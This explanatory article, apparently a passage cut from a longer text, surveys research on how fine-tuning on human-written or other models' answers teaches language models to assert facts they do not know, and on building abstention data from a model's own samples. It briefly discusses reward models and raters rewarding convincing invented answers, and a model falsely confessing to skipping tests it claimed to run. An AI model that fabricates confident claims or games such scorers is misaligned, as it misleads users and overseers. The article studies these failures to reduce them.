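# Training language models on their own outputs when the right answer depends on what the model knows

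## Why the writer of a training answer needs to know what the model knows

Companies turn language models into assistants by training them on examples of good answers. Usually someone other than the model being trained decides what a good answer is, such as a paid contractor, a researcher or another model. For many requests, such as summarizing a news article, it makes little difference who decides, because a good answer is good whichever model produces it. But if someone asks who was mayor of a small town in 1931, a model that can recall the name should give it, and a model that can't should say it doesn't know. The writer of the training example therefore needs to know whether the model can recall the name, and usually doesn't.

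Between 2021 and 2023, several researchers predicted that ordinary training on honest, correct, human-written answers could teach a model to make things up. Their argument depends on some details of how training works.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers start with pretraining. They run a huge collection of text through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next. Facts help the network predict text, so it learns many of them. The result is a base model, which writes fluently but makes a poor assistant. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) explained in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a base model may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions, because both occur in ordinary text.

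In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue the training on pairs of a prompt and a target answer. The task is still next-token prediction, except that only the answer counts. For a prompt x and a target answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives every token of the target a high probability. Only two things enter this formula: the target, and the probability that the model currently assigns to it. There is no term for whether the model had any grounds for the answer. Training pushes up a fact that the model could have supplied itself and a fact that it has never met in exactly the same way.

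In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates an answer, a scorer gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, this differs from supervised training because a grader scores each candidate response and there is no fixed "correct" answer to copy.

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, combined all of these stages. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write answers to roughly 13,000 training prompts, then fine-tuned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 on these answers. Contractors also ranked batches of four to nine model answers, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered some 31,000 prompts, and an RL algorithm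 called PPO raised the probability of answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original fine-tuned model.

In RL, a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. For a language model, it means the probabilities over possible answers. Data are on-policy when the current version of the model being trained has just generated them, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, including people, other models and older versions of the same model. The contractors' written answers were off-policy for GPT-3, while the answers in the PPO step were on-policy. Nathan Lambert makes the same distinction in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, and he defines synthetic data more broadly, as any training data that an AI model generated at least in part. A file of ChatGPT answers is therefore synthetic, but off-policy for every other model.

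One reason to prefer on-policy data, largely separate from knowledge, is that it teaches a model to continue from its own mistakes. A model trained only on other people's text gets no practice with the flawed partial sentences that its own small errors produce, so at test time one slip makes the next more likely. In the classic analysis of imitation learning that Lambert cites, an error rate of ε per step can grow to a total error on the order of εL² over L steps, and letting the learner act while an expert corrects it reduces this to εL. (Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, since their losses compare probabilities rather than count wrong actions.) On-policy distillation is a modern version of this approach, in which a student model writes the text and a stronger teacher model scores every token. This addresses the compounding errors, but the knowledge problem can remain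 even when the student writes all of its own training text, because the teacher's knowledge still enters through the scores. If the teacher gives the mayor's name a high probability, its scores will push the student towards that name whether or not the name has ever appeared in the student's training data.

### What it means for a model to know something

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights alone, without documents or a search tool. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the boundary beyond which models are particularly prone to hallucinate (make fluent factual claims that are false or unsupported). Researchers can't read a list of facts off the weights, so they put the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how many answers match a reference. It is fair to treat a fact as known if seventeen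 of twenty answers are right, and as provisionally unknown if none are, but researchers have to choose where to put the cut-off in between.

A model may know an answer that it fails to produce in twenty attempts. If it gives the right answer one time in ten, it will still miss on all twenty attempts about one time in eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A base model may fail because it continues the question with another question, when a different wording would have brought the fact out. A model that has learned to refuse a whole topic will give no answers on it, whatever its weights contain. The number of correct answers depends on the prompt and the sampling method as well as the model, whereas knowledge is supposed to be a property of the model alone. The number can also overstate what a model knows, because a model with no relevant knowledge gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time.

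The count also needs a reference answer, so someone must already know the correct answer before anyone can measure whether the model knows it.

For translation or a polite tone, the right answer depends on the prompt and hardly at all on which model is answering. A behaviour is knowledge-dependent if its correct form varies with what the particular model knows or did. The simplest example is abstaining, which means declining to answer, because "I don't know" is honest only if the model doesn't know. Stating a confidence is similar. "I'm 80% sure" is a good answer if the model is right on about 80% of the questions where it makes that claim, a property called calibration. A writer who puts their own confidence into the answer is describing themselves rather than the model. Admitting a fault depends more on what the model did than on the facts it knows. If a user asks whether the model skipped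 some of the tests it claimed to have run, the right answer depends on what happened in that session, and a scripted "yes, I skipped them" trains the model to confess to something it may never have done.

### One hundred questions

Even an honest and competent writer can do damage. Suppose that, of 100 factual questions, the writer and the model both know the answers to 50, only the writer knows 30, only the model knows 10, and neither knows 10. The writer answers the 80 questions they can and writes "I don't know" for the other 20.

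| | Model knows | Model does not know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer knows, and answers | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Writer does not know, and declines | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Thirty of the 80 answers (37.5%) train the model to assert something it does not know, and 10 of the 20 refusals train it to withhold something it knows. So 40 of the 100 examples are wrong for this model, even though a fact-checker would find no errors in the file.

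The table's columns also show what the model would learn from this file if it had some internal signal of whether it knows an answer. The examples give an answer to 50 of the 60 questions it knows (83%) and to 30 of the 40 it doesn't (75%). The model would therefore learn to answer most of the time in both cases, and only slightly more often when it knows the answer.

The writer also can't produce one set of examples that suits every model. Suppose a larger model is trained on the same 100 examples, and it knows 75 of the writer's 80 answers and the answers to 15 of the 20 questions the writer refused. Only 5 of the answers would train it to fabricate, but 15 of the refusals would train it to hide what it knows.

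### The argument from imitation

Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) describes this problem for imitation in general. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a system to make an expert's demonstrations as probable as possible. SFT on human answers is an example. Gao's concern was that the demonstrator may know more or less than the learner, and the method does not account for the difference.

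Take a human who knows more. Such a person seldom needs to ask for clarification, so the demonstrations contain few questions, and the learner will ask equally few. But the learner lacks the information that made asking unnecessary. Call the missing information h and the demonstrator's action x. The best the learner can do is to average over the possibilities,

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

and, as Gao points out, drawing an action from this average is the same as first guessing a value of h at random, according to how plausible each value seems, and then acting as if one had observed it. In the mayor example, the network might put 20% on Smith, 15% on Jones and so on. Those may be quite reasonable odds. But every example in the training file has the form "The mayor was ...", with no hedge, so the form is easy to copy exactly even when the name is not. What comes out is "The mayor was Smith",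 in the tone of someone who looked it up. The probabilities inside the network can be fine and the assertion still overconfident.

Gao considered having demonstrators put everything they know into the prompt. This would solve the problem in principle, but too much of what people know is implicit, and when they forget to include something, the learner guesses without any sign that it is guessing. He thought the reverse mismatch does less harm. A learner that knows more than its demonstrator will gather information it doesn't need and then act as badly as the demonstrator did, which wastes effort and hides its real ability. He added that the gap can also be in skill. If a person is better at mental arithmetic than the model, a model that copies how often the person uses a calculator will use one too rarely. Gao expected all this to persist in much stronger models, because the objective doesn't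 reward a model for matching its confidence to its own knowledge.

A reader of the post linked it to a DeepMind paper from the same year, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which uses causal inference to analyze a similar situation. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, each arrangement equally likely. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their outcomes learns that the opened box always contains the prize, so P(prize | box 1) = P(prize | box 2) = 1. These probabilities are correct when the expert chooses. But when the model chooses, it hasn't been told where the prize is, so it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

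The model's mistake is to treat its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. An expert who opens box 1 reveals the prize's location because the expert knew it, but the model's opening box 1 reveals nothing. Ortega and colleagues write the correct calculation as P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½, where "do" marks an action that the system itself took and that therefore provides no evidence about what came before it. They apply the same reasoning to language models, where the actions are words and the hidden variable is whatever the human authors knew or intended. A model that has just written "The mayor was Smith" will continue as though a knowledgeable person had written it.

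Gao described the harm of a confident guess, while they described what the guess does to everything after it. They illustrated this with a simulated gambling task that has five levers and an expert who usually pulls the best one. Over twenty rounds, an imitator that treated its own past pulls as evidence tended to repeat them, and it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs printed in the paper. An imitator that treated them as its own actions drifted towards the best lever in all three. Three runs only illustrate the effect, and the authors say it becomes small when the context is rich enough to reveal what the expert knew.

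According to Ortega and colleagues, more demonstrations do not help, because even a dataset that contains every possible sequence still comes from an expert with hidden information. Their remedy is to let the learner act first and then have the expert reveal what the expert would have done at that point. This requires an expert who is present during training. SFT learns from recorded demonstrations alone, a case they leave as an open problem.

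### Schulman and Goldberg apply it to chatbots

In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, brought the argument to a wider audience in a talk on truthfulness. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a pretrained network as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph. If a training question is about the genre of Star Wars and the answer is "sci-fi", the network almost certainly has that fact already, so it learns to give correct answers. If the question is about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the answer is "Solo", but the film is missing from the graph, the network learns to answer even when it doesn't know. Schulman added that incorrect training answers can have the opposite effect and teach a network to withhold information.

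Schulman proposed using supervised examples to show the model how to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, and RL to teach it when to do these things. Supervised examples can't teach the second part because it depends on what the model itself knows. The approach assumes that the model has some usable signal of what it knows; without one, no training method could teach it to abstain in the right places. The Decoder reports Schulman's view that models do seem able to estimate what they know, at least for simple questions.

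Goldberg wrote his note after the talk to spell out the reasoning. He had wondered for some time why anyone would use RL, which is slower and harder than SFT. One common answer is that supervised training penalizes a model for good paraphrases of the target, but he found that unpersuasive given how well SFT works. Another is that supervised examples only show what is right, while RL also gives the model feedback when it is wrong. He found that better, but he thought Schulman's argument mattered more and applied to one kind of request in particular.

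Goldberg distinguishes text-grounded requests, where the answer should come from a passage in the prompt, from creative ones, where the model is supposed to invent, and from knowledge-seeking ones such as "What are common causes of flu?", where the user wants a true answer from the model's own memory. For knowledge-seeking requests, supervised training works as intended when the model can already answer the question. When it can't, Goldberg sees two possible outcomes. The model may memorize that one question and answer, which does no harm and little good. Or it may generalize, as developers hope it will, and learn to produce a plausible answer whether or not it has the facts.

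Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", which seems too strong. The loss formula implies only that SFT cannot distinguish the known pairs from the unknown ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real network learns the general lesson, and after how many such pairs.

In early 2023 many groups were fine-tuning small public models on answers from OpenAI's models. The best-known of these models was Stanford's Alpaca, which used 52,000 prompts. Goldberg argued that copying a larger model has the same fault as copying people. The larger model knows things that the smaller one doesn't, so the smaller one learns to assert things it doesn't know. Where the larger model declined to answer, the smaller one may learn to decline questions it could have answered. These are the same two bad cells as in the table of the hundred questions. Schulman had predicted the same for Alpaca.

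Goldberg argues that RL avoids the problem because made-up answers are mostly wrong and will mostly score badly. A few lucky guesses may earn a reward early on, but in the long run the model does better by answering from memory or abstaining. This depends heavily on the scorer. The Decoder quotes Schulman conceding that human approval tracks "what's convincing, what sounds right", and reports his worry that raters often lack the information to verify a claim. A rater who can't tell whether a mayor's name is real or invented will reward an invented one. RL also can't teach abstaining to a model that never writes "I don't know", because it can only reinforce answers that the model generates. Goldberg suggests starting with some supervised examples of declining and then switching to RL. He says it is still an open problem how much reward an honest refusal should earn.

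### What sampling can and cannot reveal

A developer who can't look inside the model can still estimate what it knows by sampling its answers. Suppose the developer draws twenty answers to each of the hundred questions. On the 50 questions that both the writer and the model can answer, most of the samples will match the writer's answer, and the developer can keep it as the target. On the 30 that only the writer can answer, the samples will mostly be wrong, and the developer can replace the target with "I don't know". This fixes all 30 examples that taught the model to fabricate, and it works for any model because the targets are chosen using that model's own samples. This is the basic case for using a model's outputs to build its training data.

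The 20 questions that the writer couldn't answer are harder. The model answers all of them, 10 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and the writer can't tell which are which. Samples may often agree when the model knows the answer and vary when it doesn't, but a widespread myth can also produce perfect agreement. TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around such myths, includes the question of whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. A model that has read this claim often enough could say yes in 20 samples out of 20. Samples show what a model tends to assert, but finding out whether it is true requires an external check, such as a reference answer, a retrieved document, a program that can be run, or a person who investigates.

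Ortega and colleagues had already pointed out the risk of training a model on its own text without an outside check. If a large amount of that text goes into the model's next training set as ordinary data, relearning from it will only confirm the model's delusions. Goldberg proposed a method that avoids this and keeps the model's own wording, at least where a human answer exists. The model writes its own response, and a separate model, trained to compare texts, checks whether it means the same thing as the human answer. In the running example, this covers 80 questions and does nothing for the other 20.

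### Two objections

One reader of Goldberg's note disputed its argument by pointing to a chart in the InstructGPT paper of how often each model hallucinated. The supervised model hallucinated less than both the base model and the models that had gone through RL. If SFT teaches fabrication and RL corrects it, the RL models should have hallucinated less than the supervised model.

Another reader replied that the chart pools results from models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. According to that reader, in the paper's appendix the supervised model beats the main RL version only at 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because the largest model is the one most people would care about.

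More importantly, Ouyang and colleagues counted hallucinations only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the input. Goldberg calls these text-grounded requests. His argument concerns questions that the model must answer from memory, and the chart doesn't include any.

The same paper does have some evidence on questions of that kind, from TruthfulQA. With a prompt of six sample questions and answers, an automatic judge rated 27.1% of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model's answers both true and informative. The figure was 75.2% for the model trained with PPO and 68.9% for the variant called InstructGPT, which mixes some pretraining into the RL step. Goldberg would expect that order, but it is not stable. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, 85.2% of the supervised model's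 answers were true, against 61.0% for InstructGPT. Only 20.6% of the supervised model's answers were both true and informative, so most of its true answers were uninformative. Human raters also saw gains over GPT-3 on this benchmark, but Ouyang and colleagues describe them as small, though significant, which is a reason for caution about the size of the automatic gap.

The InstructGPT results don't refute Goldberg or do much to support him, because nobody had sorted the questions by whether GPT-3 knew the answers. Ouyang and colleagues write that measuring honesty would mean comparing a model's output with its belief, and that "we can't infer its beliefs". They also generally told contractors to skip evaluations that called for expertise the contractors lacked, which filtered the data by what the contractors knew without accounting for what the model knew.

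The other objection is to the assumption that the graph of facts stays fixed. A reader argued that Schulman's reasoning makes sense if fine-tuning alters only the last few layers of the network and leaves its stored knowledge alone. Developers commonly update all the weights, and then training on "Solo" might add the film to what the model knows, much as pretraining would have done. A second reader agreed, and added that the goal is to make the model more likely to answer "Solo" the next time someone asks. Goldberg would presumably reply that he had allowed for memorization and was worried about all the questions that are not in the file. But a network could both store the new fact and learn to answer other questions when it doesn't know the answer. Only experiments that establish what a model knows before training it on anything new can show how much of each happens.

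## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, could already recall. They then fine-tuned it on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and checked whether it could still recall what it had known at the start.

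The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" The model answered from memory (closed-book). Twelve types of question, such as where a person was born, appeared in both training and testing, and seven others, such as who founded a company, appeared only in a separate test. The researchers removed any overlap in names and answers between the training and test questions, so learning a new fact in training could not directly help the model on the test.

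### Four grades of knowledge

A base model's answer can change with the examples that come before the question, so Gekhman and colleagues put every question into ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of the same type. For each prompt they recorded the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers for each question to sort the facts into four grades.

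| Grade | Rule | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

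An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. The team checked 100 answers marked wrong under this strict rule and found that 90 really were wrong. The rest were paraphrases or gave more or less detail than the reference. The results also supported the Unknown grade, since even after fine-tuning, no model in the comparison of the four grades got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. The team also tried to identify unknown facts by asking the model whether the reference answer was true, but this worked less well, because the fine-tuned model later got more of those supposedly unknown questions right.

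### What the new facts did to the old ones

Each training file had 6,142 examples, and the share of Unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers trained all of the model's weights for 50 epochs, or passes through the file, by which time the model reproduced every training answer.

The model learned the Known examples (the top three grades) much faster than the Unknown ones. Accuracy on a separate set of development questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as it learned the rest.

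Accuracy fell most when the model was trained only on Unknown facts. Between the best epoch and the fiftieth, its accuracy on the full test fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. On HighlyKnown test questions, which the base model had got right with all ten prompts, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts fell from 98.7% to 98.4% on those questions.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the results from all files and epochs,

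accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

and it accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy. If the model learned Unknown examples amounting to a tenth of the file, predicted accuracy dropped by 0.8 points. The same number of Known examples raised it by 0.7.

The equation counts only examples that the model has learned, and Unknown examples had little effect on accuracy until the model learned them. When Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from a file and stopped training at the best epoch, accuracy hardly changed, even though the file was smaller. After 50 epochs, files that still contained Unknown examples did worse than the trimmed files, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the damage, but Gekhman and colleagues caution that it may work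 less well on a file that mixes many tasks, because each task may have its own best stopping point.

Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% accuracy on the full test, compared with 40.5% for fine-tuning on HighlyKnown facts, which the model is sure of. The gain came mainly from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%, and accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was only slightly lower. A likely reason is that MaybeKnown examples give the model practice at retrieving facts that it has stored but does not always produce.

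The team also took a file in which half the examples were Unknown and replaced the answers to those examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy did not change after 50 epochs. With the original answers, accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%. The model trained on the relabelled file was more reliable when it answered, but it gave fewer correct answers overall, about 36% of all test questions (61.8% of 58.7%).

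These results largely answer the objection that full fine-tuning simply adds the missing knowledge. With all of its weights free to change, PaLM 2-S learned every new fact but became worse at recalling facts it already had. Learning that the spin-off film is called "Solo", for example, could cause a model to make errors about other films. Accuracy also fell on the seven types of question that were absent from training, by at most about 6 points, compared with 14 on the familiar types.

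The experiment used only one model and short answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect on ordinary instruction data by varying only the share of claims that the base model knew.

### Copying the answers to unfamiliar examples

Two months before Gekhman and colleagues published, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, had looked at what a fine-tuned model does with questions it cannot answer. If a network has nothing that links a training question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and define it as the single distribution of answers P that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples,

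P_unf = arg min_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the target answer for example i, or the reward function in RL. The question itself does not appear in the formula, so the guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. In SFT it is simply the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples. They predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever it met an unfamiliar question after training.

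They tested the prediction on Meta's base model Llama 2 7B, using the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They fine-tuned one model on questions whose correct letters were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For a second model, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's moved towards an even split between B and C.

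They also trained three models on trivia questions. They trained the first on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. They trained the second to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. They trained the third on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and it declined about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. So a model learns when to refuse only if the refusals in its training data are for questions that this particular model cannot answer.

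Added knowledge cannot explain these results. The test questions were new, and learning some extra facts should not make a model choose B and C more often than the other options on questions it could not answer.

RL gave the same pattern. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. When declining also scored −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a guess could not score lower. When declining scored 0, they increasingly declined. A guess that is right with probability p scores 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, so if declining scores 0, it is the better choice whenever p is below 0.6. Goldberg left open how much an honest refusal should earn, and a developer can use this calculation to set that reward, at least after deciding how bad a wrong answer is.

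A reward model has to score long answers such as biographies, and some of their claims may be unfamiliar to it too. Kang and colleagues showed that if all the unfamiliar examples in its training data have high scores, it gives high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. RL then rewards the language model for inventing details. They argued that scores that are too low do less harm, because they only make the language model more cautious.

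They trained a cautious scorer, which they call a conservative reward model, on examples generated by the same base model, Llama 2 7B. When this model writes about an unfamiliar person, it mostly makes mistakes, so the unfamiliar examples mostly get low scores. An outside fact-checker, FActScore, supplied the scores, with 2 points for each true fact and minus 3 for each false one. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which knows things that Llama 2 doesn't. FActScore labelled those answers in the same way.

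| Average share of true facts | SFT only | RL with standard reward model | RL with conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

With the conservative reward model, the writer produced about as many true facts as with the standard one, and far fewer false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model made up a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy, while the RL model described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets. In this experiment, the model's own outputs were better training data than those of a more knowledgeable model, but the labels still came from an external check.

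### A habit of guessing, or damage to old facts

Because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of question, Gekhman and colleagues thought their model had probably learned to give answers without any basis in what it knew. But they noted that they had not tested whether it still stored the facts it now got wrong or had lost them.

In 2026, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argued in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that much of the effect is a form of forgetting. They repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and on Llama 3.1. They trained the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Its accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts rose to 93% and then fell to 78% as it learned the Unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

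There are three possible explanations, which predict different results in some experiments. The model may learn to answer regardless of what it knows. It may run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or the new facts may interfere with old facts that have similar representations.

| Change to the training data | Habit of guessing | Lack of room | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts about name-like places instead of random codes | Same damage | Same damage | More damage |
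| Many more facts about random codes | Damage whenever the facts are unknown | Damage grows | Little damage |
| Different answers to unfamiliar questions | Model copies the new answers when unsure | No prediction | No prediction |

To test the first two rows, Kaplan and colleagues taught the small model to match made-up places to real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while learning a million facts about places with codes lowered it by no more than 4.

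This is strong evidence against a general lack of room. It also counts against a simpler kind of spillover, in which newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes in a review of earlier work. If that were the main cause, the codes should have done as much harm as the names, because the countries were equally real in both cases.

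Kaplan and colleagues then replaced one or two pieces of each made-up name with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's internal representations of these names resembled those of real cities. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. The closer the representations were, the more the model forgot after learning 10,000 facts.

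| Made-up place | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Full name-like string | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this by treating the network as a memory that links a representation of each subject to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to how much the two representations overlap. With many new facts these small pushes accumulate. Their approximate formula is

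Pr(forgetting a fact) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function, m is the right answer's lead over its closest rival before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate, d is the dimension of the representation, and S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. A million new facts do little harm if the overlap is tiny, and facts with a small lead should be the first to go. In line with this, MaybeKnown facts lost about 21 points in the small model, compared with about 13 for HighlyKnown ones. The formula is a simplification, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that it predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much.

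They also found a remedy that uses the model's own outputs. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a copy. As training continued on both known and unknown facts, they added a penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities for each token:

loss = ordinary SFT loss + λ × KL(copy ‖ current model)

KL measures how far two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, called self-distillation, reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2. The model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary SFT. Penalizing changes to the weights helped much less. On 15,000 examples from the Alpaca data, ordinary SFT ended 7.4 points below the best accuracy seen in any run, and self-distillation ended 1.7 points below it. That test had only 229 questions, so the two methods differed by about 13 questions. Ordinary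 SFT finished 2.6 points below the model before fine-tuning, so training on a realistic file may do only modest damage.

The results don't rule out a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues assume that such a habit would do equal harm whatever the new places are called, but a habit can also depend on context. A model trained on city-like names might learn to guess about Milan, while one trained only on codes might not. Their main measure also covers facts that the model knew well, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions that it couldn't answer before training. Interference can explain why a model starts to put Milan in Greece, but not why it chooses between B and C on an unfamiliar exam question, or why it says "I don't know" when developers relabel the right examples.

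Both effects are probably real, and they call for different remedies. Self-distillation protects the facts a model already has, but it gives the model no reason to decline a question about a mayor it has never heard of. Teaching it to decline requires changing the training answers or the rewards. The wrong answers could help separate the two effects further. If interference is the cause, wrong answers about Milan should shift towards the countries of the made-up places it most resembles, whereas blind guesses should follow the overall mix of answers to unfamiliar questions.

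### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "forgotten" facts may still be in the weights, and that fine-tuning may only have damaged the model's ability to retrieve them. Facts that a researcher labels as unknown before training may also be in the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often language models store a fact they cannot recall.

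One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to continue the text or answer a direct question. The fact counted as stored if the model got either task right more than half the time. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass the same threshold on four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, it had to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

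The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since storage requires only one success and recall requires four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 66% of the time.

Other comparisons suggest the gap is more than an artefact. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% from the least popular, but of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Most models also had more trouble with reverse questions, but these were no harder in multiple-choice form, where the models only had to recognize the answer.

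Letting the models reason before answering helped a great deal. Models built for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they didn't seem to have stored. The questions required no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored.

Gekhman and colleagues' rule was much more lenient towards the model, since a single right answer out of 170 made a fact Known. Many of the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues counted would be MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown under that rule, so these numbers don't mean that a third of the facts labelled Unknown were in memory. Model size also matters. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters, but only 23% at 27 billion. An "unknown"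 fact will often be missing from a small model, while a large model is more likely to have stored it but failed to recall it when asked.

If a model will later reason before it replies, a developer who samples direct answers from it will therefore label some facts unknown that the model could have recalled. "I don't know" would be the wrong training answer for those questions.

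## Teaching a model to say it does not know

To train a model to decline questions it can't answer, a developer needs examples that pair those questions with refusals. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for building such examples from the model's own answers.

One study put every training question to a base model once and compared its answer with the reference. Questions it got right went into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. In both sets, the training target was the reference answer, followed by a question about whether the model was sure it had answered accurately, and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. If the model had failed to name a town's mayor, for example, it would learn to write the correct name and then write that it was unsure.

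The team tested this on LLaMA, an early family of open models from Meta. They measured average precision, which is high when the answers a model is most confident about are mostly right. On MMLU questions from subjects in the training set, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less than a point, and on factual questions from unfamiliar domains it scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary SFT.

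A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. If the model names the mayor correctly 70% of the time, a single answer still has a 30% chance of putting that question in the uncertain set. The recipe also trains the model on correct answers to questions it got wrong, which teaches it new facts and has the side effects that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

In a variant called R-Tuning-U, the model answers each question ten times, and nobody needs a reference answer to sort the questions. The researchers computed the entropy of the ten answers,

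u = − Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the ten that gave answer a. If all ten agree, u is 0, and if all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest entropy got "I am unsure". This variant generally scored higher than the original. But it calls half of the questions uncertain however much the model knows, and it puts a myth that the model repeats ten times in the certain set.

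### Ten answers and a cut-off

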